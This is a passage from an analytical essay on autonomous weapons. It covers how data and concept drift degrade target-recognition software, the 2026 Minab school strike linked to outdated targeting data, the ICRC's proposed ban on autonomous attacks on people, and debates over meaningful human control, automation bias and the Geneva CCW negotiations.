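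Engineers call a change in P(x) alone input drift or data drift. It happens when snow covers the fields, the army buys a different camera, or the enemy paints its tanks. The correct labels stay the same, and a person could still recognize a tank in snow, but the software fails because it was trained on too few such pictures. In a demonstration that the Kyiv Independent watched, light rain blurred a drone's camera and sent the drone off course for some 20 minutes before it recovered and found its practice target, a civilian car.

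Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability that a given image x belongs to category y. Suppose that most civilians have fled a zone and 80 per cent of the pickups still driving there are military. An army trains a detector on footage from the zone and treats every pickup as a target. Later the civilians come back, and only 20 per cent of the pickups are military. The detector still identifies every pickup without error, but the share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles has risen from one in five to four in five.

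Engineers who reran the original test would get a perfect score both times. Raising the decision threshold would not help either, because military and civilian pickups look alike and get the same score, so any threshold lets the weapon attack all of them or none. (An army that applied the 0.95 threshold from earlier would never have accepted the profile, since even at the start only 80 per cent of the pickups were military.)

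What changed was a fact outside the picture. If z stands for whether civilians are living in the zone, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Both of the conditional probabilities in the example stayed fixed. A pickup was military with probability 0.8 while civilians were away and 0.2 while they were at home. Only z changed, and the camera does not record z. An officer who has heard that families are returning knows more about the pickups than the software does.

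This problem affects tanks much less. Civilians don't drive them, so a working tank in an image is almost certain to be a military objective, even after people move back into the zone.

### Enemies who adapt and orders that change

Unlike the weather, an enemy deliberately looks for changes that will defeat the software. Russian forces have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes, which experts told Euromaidan Press are meant to confuse recognition models. After Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, Russian crews repainted aircraft and put tyres on them so they would no longer match stored images, according to Stepanenko. Repainting is cheap and quick, but engineers need new footage before they can respond.

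Decoys pose a different problem because they make a familiar image less reliable evidence of a real target. If half the tank shapes in a field are wood and canvas, an image of a tank shows a real one only half the time. The Ukrainian ministry says its software tells decoys from real equipment by their geometry, surface texture and heat. Decoy builders who learn this can add a heater to imitate a real tank's heat. This hardly matters for civilians, because a drone that destroys an isolated decoy usually harms nobody.

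Civilians are in much more danger when soldiers start using civilian vehicles or wearing plain clothes. Suppose soldiers take over 50 of the 1,000 white vans in a district. An army under attack from those vans will be tempted to add white vans to its target profile, though 950 of them would still be civilian. The update would then make the software worse at distinguishing civilians from soldiers, even if it became better at stopping the soldiers.

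Stored labels can become wrong even when nothing in the zone changes. If a headquarters orders that from Monday drones may attack only pickups with a visible gun, many of the labels for pickups will be wrong that day. A change in how a state interprets the law can have the same effect. The Pentagon adopted a presumption of civilian status in 2023, so an American annotator might have labelled the same doubtful building differently in 2022 and 2024.

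The table shows which of these changes an army could notice from new images alone, before anyone had established what the images really showed.

| Change | What shifts | Do new images reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, a new camera or stripes on tanks | P(x) | Usually, once there are enough of them |
| Decoy tanks | P(y \| x) | Only if the decoys differ visibly from real tanks |
| Civilians return with their pickups | P(y \| x), and perhaps P(x) | Only if the number of pickups rises |
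| Soldiers take over civilian vans | P(y \| x) | Usually not |
| New rules of engagement | The definition of y, and so P(y \| x) | No |

### The school in Minab

Out-of-date target information appears to have contributed to one of the worst American strikes in decades. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. A local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media put the total at 168, and AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there has been no final count.

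The school building was once inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's satellite analysis, reports that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. In March 2026, two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might have caused the strike. The New York Times reported the military's preliminary finding the same day. According to Crust News's summary, US Central Command had relied on coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose records still listed the school as part of the compound.

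The Pentagon's full findings are known mainly through leaks. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth were holding back the nearly finished report until after the elections on 3 November. It reportedly blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI.

凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese article relaying American press coverage, adds that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining battlefield intelligence, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for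 identifying gaps in the intelligence.

Investigators also examined whether AI models had caused the mistake, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to the leaked account, the problem with AI was more that staff relied on software for a check it was not making than that a program misread a picture.

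The strike is a clear case of a category that changed while a stored label did not, although it did not involve an autonomous weapon choosing its own target. AP reports that UN experts concluded the school was the intended point of impact. If x is the database entry for that location, P(y | x) had drifted from "military" to "school" years before the strike. If x is a recent photograph, there was no concept drift, since painted walls and a football pitch suggested a school in 2026 just as they had in 2018. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image from 1 December 2025 with people visible in front of the building. A second look at a recent image might well have been enough here, whereas looking again could not have solved the problem with the pickups.

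Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target more than negligence, because the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. It also said that the Americans had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, so the old database entry may not have been the only cause. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

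If the mission's reasoning is right, drift is also a legal problem, because a state that attacks knowing its target data may be out of date could be acting recklessly.

### Why the true label seldom comes back

An army could detect concept drift quite quickly if it learned what it had hit. In the pickup example, accurate investigations of five strikes would usually be enough to detect the change. Investigators would find at least four civilian vehicles about 74 per cent of the time after the change, and less than 1 per cent of the time before it.

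Getting five answers is hard. The impact destroys an attack drone's camera and leaves a burnt pickup on enemy territory, where the attacking army cannot interview the driver's family. The last frames show a pickup, which is what the software was looking for, so the crew records a success. If investigators properly examine one strike in 20, the army will have carried out about 100 strikes by the time it has five answers, and about 80 of them will have hit civilian vehicles. Nobody investigates when the software holds fire, so wrong decisions not to strike leave even less evidence.

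Minab was an unusually easy case because the target was a building whose location and purpose outsiders could check, and, according to 凤凰网, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Even so, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed its intelligence review. An official quoted by Crust News said that "there was no detailed analysis conducted". Such findings can take months to reach the people who maintain target data, if they arrive at all, and most strikes on a single pickup get no such attention.

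### Monitoring, retraining and expiry dates

Software can compare new images with the training set and warn operators when they differ too much. This is a reasonable defence against snow and zebra stripes, but it may not detect returning civilians. If the zone had 80 military and 20 civilian pickups and the army units stay, 300 more civilian pickups must arrive before the military share falls to 20 per cent, and that fourfold rise in traffic is easy to spot. But if most of the soldiers leave and civilians replace them one for one, the number of pickups stays at 100. The comparison would then show nothing unusual, even though a larger share of the pickups would be civilian.

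Retraining works well for input drift because annotators can see that a striped tank is a tank, but for concept drift they need to find out who owns the vehicles. Engineers also have to discard the old data. If they kept 10,000 old images of pickups, 80 per cent of them military, and added 1,000 new ones, 20 per cent of them military, about 75 per cent of the combined set would still be labelled military, and the retrained program would score pickups much as it did before. If they used only the new images, the program would learn to give pickups a low score and the weapon would stop attacking them. That would be the right result, but the army could have got it sooner by deleting "pickup" from the target list. Letting the software retrain itself during an operation would be even faster, but some of the rules proposed in Geneva would forbid it.

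An army can set an expiry date for a target profile or database entry, after which the weapon cannot use it until someone has checked it again. This does not require anyone to detect the change. The right period depends on how fast the situation might change. Suppose 99 per cent of the pickups in an evacuated zone are military and the share could fall by one percentage point a day. An army that requires 95 per cent would have to renew the profile every four days.

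The Pentagon's target-development platform already had something close to an expiry date before the Minab strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays what three sources told CNN, that the platform had built-in alerts to verify old intelligence again. The sources said officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. An alert that people under pressure can dismiss is a weak safeguard. Software that refused to use an expired entry would be stronger, but commanders would resist it because it might also block an urgent attack on a target that was still valid. One compromise would be to let a named senior officer override the block and record the reason.

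Limits on area and time reduce the opportunity for drift. In Ukraine's reported procedure, an operator brings the drone to one grid before the software starts searching. If a reconnaissance crew has just checked that grid and seen no civilian traffic, P(y | x) is unlikely to change much in a flight of a few minutes. The limit helps much less if the crew last checked a month ago. It also does not help when a vehicle changes use during the flight, like the bus in the ICRC's example.

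Lawyers would also need to review the weapon again. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, but it does not specify when a software update makes an old weapon new. Colijn and Podar object that negotiators in Geneva put too much trust in testing before deployment, because a program can pass and then lose accuracy as the war goes on. Reviewing the weapon after every update would be slow if lawyers had to start from the beginning. It would be quicker if annotators had recorded facts separately from legal labels, as they could for the disputed cooks and bomb-makers. Engineers could then relabel the whole collection in an afternoon, except for the pickups whose drivers nobody had identified.

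## The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous attacks on people

An expiry date on a target profile guards against changes that take days, but a soldier can surrender within seconds, and no army could recheck a profile that often. Partly for this reason, the ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to targeting equipment built for war. It has called for binding rules since 2021. Its position paper of October 2025 gives the legal argument at length, and its working paper of March 2026 applies that argument to cases such as a bus that has stopped carrying troops.

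### From human judgment to a ban

The argument runs as follows:

1. The rules on attacks bind people, so people must judge whether an attack is lawful. Machines may carry out technical tasks but cannot make that judgment.
2. Nobody chooses the target after activation. The user must therefore make the judgment beforehand, for every strike the weapon might carry out.
3. A judgment made in advance holds only if the target's legal classification will probably stay the same until the strike.
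4. A person's classification depends on conduct, intention and injury, which can change in seconds. The classification of a tank or a warship rarely changes.
5. Autonomous weapons should therefore never target people, and should target only objects that are military by nature.

The ICRC's proposed treaty would also ban weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind, and expects the ban to cover many weapons whose software keeps learning after launch. Armies could use the remaining weapons only where there are no civilians, and within limits on time, area and the number of strikes. As far as feasible, an operator would have to supervise each weapon and be able to switch it off.

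In 2021 the ICRC said that states should rule out attacks on people by autonomous weapons. In a later paper, it made a more cautious legal claim, that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such attacks would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. Because this claim is about risk, it does not by itself show that every such attack would be unlawful. The ICRC adds that using these weapons against people is ethically unacceptable, an objection the paper does not develop, and that a clear rule is easier to apply than a fresh assessment each time.

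### Who may assess the law

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets. Almost everyone accepts that these are people and that they remain responsible. Sari argues that they need not do all the verification themselves, because the article does not specify what methods they may use. He adds that the French text, "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", is not confined to human beings. This argument is weak, because a French reader would normally take "ceux qui" to mean people.

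The Swiss lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Sari cites, offers a better argument. He agrees that the law of war addresses only humans, but he thinks planners may be far from an attack in time and place if they set the parameters and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them.

Damian Copeland, who writes on legal reviews of autonomous weapons, objects that some rules use words such as "recognise" and "doubt", which seem to require a human mind. Sari replies that a program can apply the presumption of civilian status by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That works for doubt about whether a man is armed, which the program can measure, but not for doubt about whether the law allows anyone to shoot him.

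### When verification is complete

Sari's main objection concerns timing. The duty is to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which he reads as the particular people or objects the weapon will strike. National practice supports him. The Norwegian manual says that planning an attack on a person includes locating "the right person", and the Danish and Norwegian manuals both say that putting someone on an approved list does not complete the verification. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to infer from the kind of area that attacks there were lawful, and looked instead at who had been the target in each incident.

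The user cannot finish verifying a target before activating the weapon, because there is no particular target yet. Sari thinks this leaves two options for anyone who says that machines may never make legal assessments. They can conclude that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, including the missile defences that navies have used for decades, or they can accept that a machine may carry out part of the verification. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two Israeli law professors, draw the first conclusion because they believe the law requires attackers to exercise a discretion that machines lack. The ICRC does not conclude that all autonomous weapons are unlawful.

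Part of the ICRC's paper supports Sari. The ICRC writes that attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves. Because this duty continues during the attack, it cannot have ended at activation. The ICRC would therefore require supervision and a way to intervene, but would accept a self-destruct mechanism where these are not feasible.

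The ICRC could answer that it asks users to be satisfied about every possible strike, not to verify each target. If only enemy submarines could trigger a weapon in a stretch of sea, the user does not need to know which one it will hit. The weapon still has to match a sonar signal to its profile, which the ICRC would call a technical task and Sari would call the last part of verification. The choice of term hardly matters for submarines, but it matters a great deal for people, because a match with "man carrying a rifle" leaves most of the legal questions unanswered.

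Sari thinks the law requires people to be involved in verifying a target when they can feasibly do so with more confidence than a machine, other things being equal. He would allow a machine to verify a target alone only if it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely humanitarian harm, for instance when a human check would take so long that the attack would lose its purpose.

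This undermines the claim that machines must never share in legal work. A weaker claim could still support the ban: that no machine can yet establish a person's status as reliably as the law demands. But better technology might refute that claim. Diego Mauri, another lawyer whom Sari cites, makes this criticism of arguments from context in general. The ICRC, however, wants a rule that would still apply after the software improves.

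### How long a person's status lasts

As Sparrow pointed out about surrender, much depends on how long the weapon takes to strike. Suppose that over two hours of fighting a fifth of the soldiers in a position surrender or suffer disabling wounds, that the risk is the same in every minute, and that these soldiers stay in the position. In any 30 seconds, only about one soldier in 1,000 changes status. After an hour, about 11 per cent have surrendered or been disabled. The same soldiers would therefore pass the stability test for a munition that strikes within half a minute and fail it for one that circles for an hour. This is a good reason for a strict time limit, which the ICRC also wants, but a weaker reason for excluding people as targets altogether.

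The proposed ban also rests on the fact that the user does not know who will trigger the weapon, and so does not know that person's status. A time limit does not change this. A weapon that searches for rifles would kill a man who has guarded sheep with a rifle all week, even though his status has not changed since the weapon was activated.

Some lawyers reply that certain battlefields contain only combatants. William Boothby, a former British military lawyer whom Sari cites, thinks that for the foreseeable future autonomous attack decisions are unlikely to comply with the law except in unusual places with no civilians. A desert tank battle or a line of trenches might qualify. The weapon would not have to tell soldiers from civilians there, but it would still have to spare medics, the wounded and anyone who surrenders.

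How an area came to be empty also matters. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, warned in a policy note of November 2019 about armies that clear an area to suit their autonomous weapons. People found there may have to show that they are not targets, although the law requires the attacker to establish that they are. An old man who refuses to leave an evacuated village is still a civilian. The ICRC's proposed treaty would allow autonomous attacks on equipment only where no civilians are present, and would ban such attacks on soldiers even there.

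Objects are less stable as targets than the argument suggests, because there are often people inside them. If a tank's crew climb out to surrender, the tank remains a military objective but the crew are protected. The proposed ban covers only weapons that target humans "directly", so a munition could still search for tanks and kill everyone inside. One defence of this difference is that civilians very rarely ride in tanks, so a tank is good evidence of its occupants' status. The difference is harder to defend if the objection is that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, because a tank's crew have the same claim to dignity as the infantry beside it. Article 36 supports a ban on targeting people but considers it insufficient, partly because many of its objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects.

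### Large numbers and the denial of quarter

Article 40 of the protocol forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or disabling wounds may break this rule, particularly when they are used in swarms.

Suppose each munition kills one person and a company has 100 soldiers. If an army sends 20 munitions, 80 soldiers survive and can surrender to the troops who arrive later. If it sends 120, the munitions may keep diving until every soldier is dead, however many put up their hands after the first few explosions.

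A heavy bombardment is not normally a denial of quarter, even though an artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either. But an observer who sees men surrendering can tell the gunners to stop, whereas munitions already circling and out of contact may be impossible to recall. They also seek out individuals, including people a shell would have missed.

The ICRC says only that such use may violate the rule, depending on the circumstances. The argument is strong against launching 120 munitions that nobody can recall. It is less convincing against launching five that an operator is watching, and it would be much weaker if the weapons could reliably recognise surrender. Like the stability test, it supports limiting the number of weapons and requiring a means of recall at least as well as it supports a complete ban.

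### Why a visible weapon does not settle a person's status

Article 36 argues that detecting a firearm would not make the person holding it a valid target, even if the software also had data on clothing, gestures, height and location. The table lists some people whom a weapon profile would classify correctly and some whom it would misclassify.

| Person | Weapon in view? | Lawful target? |
|---|---|---|
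| Soldier on guard with a rifle | Yes | Yes |
| Soldier with both hands raised and a rifle slung on his back | Yes | No, if he is clearly surrendering |
| Army medic with a pistol for self-defence | Yes | No |
| Herder guarding livestock | Yes | No |
| Soldier asleep in a barracks | No | Yes |
| Civilian directing mortar fire by phone | No | Yes, while he is doing it |

If 40 men in a district carry rifles and 12 of them are fighters, a weapon that attacked everyone with a rifle would attack 28 men who are not fighters, 70 per cent of the total, even if it identified every rifle correctly. Trabucco and Heller, whose 2022 article is among the best academic defences of autonomous weapons, mention a scanner that identifies weapons on people passing through a doorway with nearly 95 per cent accuracy, but even a perfectly accurate scanner would not show which of the 40 men were fighters.

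John Canning, the early American writer on armed robots, suggested another way to avoid the problem, which was to have machines attack weapons and leave the people carrying them to human soldiers. This suits an artillery piece, which is a military objective whoever is standing next to it, and the machine could warn the crew to get away first. But a munition that destroys a rifle in a man's hands will probably kill him. The herder's rifle is also not a military objective, since it contributes nothing to military action. The machine would therefore have to find out whose rifle it was, which brings back the question Canning wanted to avoid.

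His idea also exposes a gap in the proposed ban. The ICRC counts enemy weapons among the objects that are military by nature. An army could therefore program a munition to search for assault rifles and claim that it was not targeting people. To close this gap, a treaty would have to define targeting a person to include using a profile that matches something the person is holding or wearing.

Article 36 also objects to the process itself, even when the weapon strikes the right person. One objection is that a commander may choose to spare someone who fits the description of a lawful target, whereas a program that fires at every match cannot spare anyone. That is true, but an officer who orders a bombardment also decides once for everyone in the area. Another objection is that profiles built on sex and age could leave civilian men less protected than civilian women, as critics said of signature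 strikes.

### Putting the law into software

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who argued that machines could hold fire in uncertain cases, also proposed an "ethical governor" to make them comply with the law. It would be a final check between the targeting software and the weapon. Programmers would write the law of war and the army's own orders as constraints, and the governor would block any shot that violated one.

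A governor of this kind can apply its constraints only to the facts it receives. If a constraint forbids the weapon to fire at a person who has surrendered, another part of the program must first recognise the surrender. If it doesn't, the governor will allow the shot. Article 36 calls the idea an imaginary technical fix and criticises it for treating legal interpretation as a calculation.

A governor could enforce some rules by calculation alone. It could easily keep a weapon inside a rectangle on a map, stop it after two strikes, switch it off after 20 minutes or keep it from striking a hospital's coordinates. These rules resemble the limits on area, number and time that the ICRC wants for attacks on equipment. Arkin's proposal therefore seems most useful for enforcing restrictions people have already worked out, and least useful for deciding whether a particular man is a fighter.

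### Machines and frightened soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons say that critics compare them with an ideal soldier. Arkin, as summarised by Trabucco and Heller, gives six reasons to expect machines to do better than human soldiers. Machines need not protect themselves, and they will have better sensors than human eyes. They do not feel fear, hatred or exhaustion. People under pressure often ignore evidence that contradicts their expectations, and machines would not. Machines can also combine information from more sources more quickly, and they could report crimes committed by the human soldiers serving alongside them.

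Trabucco and Heller describe a case from Afghanistan in which American soldiers saw a group of women and girls cutting grass. There had been attacks on Americans in the area, so the soldiers expected trouble. The women were using their headscarves to carry the grass, and without them the soldiers took the group for men. They mistook the sickles for guns and opened fire, killing one woman and injuring four others aged between six and seventeen. A machine would not have been afraid, and it would not have been subject to an effect that psychologists have found in experiments, where people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

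The legal scholar Elliot Winter divides the task into observation, recognition and judgment. Trabucco and Heller think that machines are clearly better than people at observation, because they do not tire and their sensors detect more than human eyes do. They wrote in 2022 that recognition was still difficult in crowded cities but improving quickly, and that machines lagged behind people in judgment. Software has become much better at recognition and reasoning since then.

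The grass-cutters' case is favourable to autonomous weapons because the soldiers' worst mistakes were in recognising what they saw. Software that could tell a sickle from a rifle might have saved the grass-cutters. But if they had been carrying rifles to protect themselves from bandits, recognising the rifles correctly would have counted against them. Deciding whether to attack would then have required a judgment about why they were armed, and even very capable software would have lacked the information to make it.

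Trabucco and Heller also claim that a machine would not mistake people for enemies simply because it expected to find enemies there. That is doubtful for software trained mostly on combat footage, which would tend to make the same mistake as soldiers, even though it has no expectations in the human sense.

Trabucco and Heller's evidence about human error is weaker than it looks. They report that friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War. The proportion is so high partly because Iraqi forces destroyed only eight. They also report that misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. Neither figure shows how often soldiers misidentify people, which a comparison with machines would require. Trabucco and Heller admit that nobody has systematically compared the two, and they call for research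 that would break each legal rule into tasks and measure how well soldiers and machines perform them.

A fair comparison should also include remotely controlled drones. A pilot several kilometres away does not need to shoot first in self-defence, so an army can get some of the advantages Arkin claims for autonomous weapons and still have a person choose the target. Remote control does not guarantee good decisions, since the team that killed Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul was in no danger from his car. Still, the fear that soldiers on foot feel is not in itself a reason to prefer an autonomous drone to a piloted one.

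Lower error rates would not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If soldiers carry out 300 attacks and 2 per cent hit the wrong person, they make six mistakes. If cheap autonomous drones allow the army to carry out 1,000 attacks, an error rate of 1 per cent results in ten mistakes.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a ban can argue that the law of war already forbids the attacks that worry the ICRC. The United States submitted a working paper on autonomy to the Geneva negotiators on 2 September 2025. According to Sari, it analyses autonomous weapons as weapons that apply force, and notes that they need sensors such as cameras or radar to detect possible targets. This description fits the view that existing law is enough, because weapons described this way can be judged by the usual tests, such as whether the user can aim them at a military objective and limit their effects. It does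 not by itself show that a weapon which searches for people would pass those tests.

Both sides can appeal to the rule that attackers must choose the feasible means that best spares civilians. Trabucco and Heller say that if an autonomous weapon does this better than soldiers, a state that owns one will have to use it. The ICRC says that if a weapon under human control would reduce the danger to civilians, the rule may require that weapon, and that the speed of an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping a feasible precaution. The rule could require different weapons in different battles. A complete ban would forbid the autonomous weapon even in a battle where it was safer for civilians, which is why Trabucco and Heller consider the campaign for a ban unethical.

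The ICRC agrees that a proper legal review should already exclude many of these weapons. But it notes that states disagree about what existing law requires, so one government's review may approve a weapon that another's would reject. It adds that weapons treaties have never been limited to weapons that are unlawful in every possible use.

The ICRC's main precedent is the landmine, which it regards as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. States agreed to restrict mines in 1980, and in 1996 they added rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could remain active. Most states decided that this was still not enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban mines that a person sets off, while mines designed for vehicles remained lawful. Trabucco and Heller reply that nearly every state that had made, traded or used anti-personnel mines either stayed out of the treaty or rejected a complete ban. The ICRC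 acknowledges that military powers are reluctant, but reports that the number of victims has fallen greatly since 1997. The treaty seems to have worked fairly well without the holdouts, though it might have prevented less harm if they had been fighting most of the wars.

The ICRC believes bans have worked best when states agreed on them before any army had used the weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995. It says there is still time to ban autonomous attacks on people, because armies now use autonomous weapons only against objects. Consistent with this, the drones that Ukraine's defence ministry describes as searching a map grid look for vehicles. But other drones already lock onto soldiers whom a pilot has picked out, and making a drone search for soldiers by itself may require little more than new software.

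The ICRC and the UN secretary-general had asked governments to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. On 20 November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that a review conference in Geneva had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to start negotiations. The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (2026) reports that delegates agreed to two more years of discussions.

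## Human control in American policy and the Geneva talks

The ICRC's proposed ban would limit what an autonomous weapon may attack. Governments have argued more about how much control people should keep over the weapon, whatever its target. That argument began in April 2013, when the campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

### What makes control meaningful

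The British government had already promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 thought this meant little unless ministers explained what the person in control would know and do. In a memorandum that November, it listed three elements of human control. The people responsible for an attack need enough information about the target area, the likely effects and why any particular object has been identified as a target. Someone must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the outcome.

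An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a person on Lavender's list is a man takes a positive action. But he learns almost nothing about why the software marked that person, so Article 36 would not call his control meaningful.

The phrase "individual attacks" is open to dispute. If a munition strikes three vehicles in an hour, the ICRC counts three attacks, while a commander might count one, covered by a single decision before launch. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) focuses instead on the stored profile, and proposes using it to help define these weapons and making it subject to rules. For the problem of classification, the profile is a better focus than the trigger, because annotators and programmers may settle who counts as a target months before launch.

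### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out the best-known theory of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their theory, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, has two conditions.

They call the first one tracking. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One can test this by changing a single fact. If a radar crew switches off its transmitter, the Harpy breaks off its dive, so it tracks whether the radar is transmitting. If families return to an evacuated zone, software that recognises pickups gives them the same scores as before. In the earlier notation, where x is the image and z is whether civilians are living in the zone, the weapon fails to track z if

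P(strike | x, z = civilians present) = P(strike | x, z = civilians absent).

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold him responsible for those effects. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 knew they would have to answer for firing, but their training had not taught them how easily the software's criteria could match a friendly jet. The people who wrote the criteria understood them better but had no part in the decision to fire. The tracing condition is meant to prevent this separation of responsibility from understanding.

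On this theory, having a person approve each strike is neither enough for meaningful control nor always necessary. A pilot who confirms whatever the screen shows may have less control than a crew that studies an empty desert before sending a Harpy over it.

Disputed categories make it hard to decide whose reasons count. If an army accepts Schmitt's view that the cook in an armed group is a lawful target, and builds a weapon that attacks cooks, the weapon responds perfectly to that army's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to the relevant moral reasons, not to whatever a commander wants, but Schmitt and Melzer disagree about what those reasons are. Tracking is also a matter of degree, and the theory does not specify how much is enough. The theory is more useful for finding where control failed than for writing a target profile.

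### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, uses a different phrase, requiring that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 edition, which the think tank CNAS (2023) published with notes by its staff, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

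American diplomats told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level of human judgment may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. They also distinguished judgment from manual control. They cared most that a weapon carries out its commander's intentions, and thought automation may help it do so.

This has some merit, since a homing missile may carry out a commander's intention more accurately than an unguided shell. But tracking requires more than carrying out an intention. A commander may exercise plenty of judgment before launching a drone to destroy military pickups, and the drone may still destroy pickups of every kind. A critic would add that an "appropriate" level of judgment could be very low.

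The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or get further instructions from an operator. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and again after changing it. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not rule out people as targets.

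These rules are mainly procedural. They would make an American officer ask how well a classifier performs, which is valuable, but they do not settle which legal test its labels should follow.

### Experiments on people who rely on machines

Both phrases assume that a person will use the judgment the rules reserve for them. Psychologists have tested this in studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even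 though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is closer to target identification. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how well tested they said the source was.

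People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the description of the aid's competence.

This finding gives armies reason for caution if they plan to give operators a short course on AI, but the evidence is limited. Horowitz and Kahn measured what participants already knew and did not train them, so something else about people with a little knowledge might explain the result. The participants were also members of the public, and no one's life was at stake.

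Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested decisions with higher apparent stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw images of enemies and civilians in quick succession, then decided from memory whether to fire at one of them. A robot gave randomly generated opinions. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially.

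Deferring to software isn't always a mistake. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right with probability r, the software is right with probability s, their errors are independent, and the reviewer gives way in a share c of disagreements. Where there are two possible answers, the final decision is right with probability

rs + c(1 − r)s + (1 − c)r(1 − s).

With r = 0.7, s = 0.9 and c = 2/3, the reviewer using the software is right about 83 per cent of the time, better than the reviewer alone but worse than the software alone. If conditions change and the software is right only half the time, a reviewer who still gives way as often is right about 57 per cent of the time. He would do better to ignore the software, but he cannot know that unless someone finds out what the strikes hit.

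### From the December draft to the September report

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of governmental experts chaired by Dutch Ambassador Robert in den Bosch spent three years on a text. The text's compromise phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American "judgment" and "appropriate" with the campaigners' "control" and left out "meaningful".

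The *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's draft of 18 December, lists measures that states should take to ensure such control, several of which bear directly on classification. A human should assess the legal obligations, particularly for identifying, selecting and attacking targets. Those responsible should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, including by learning in real time, without human intervention. States should also confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

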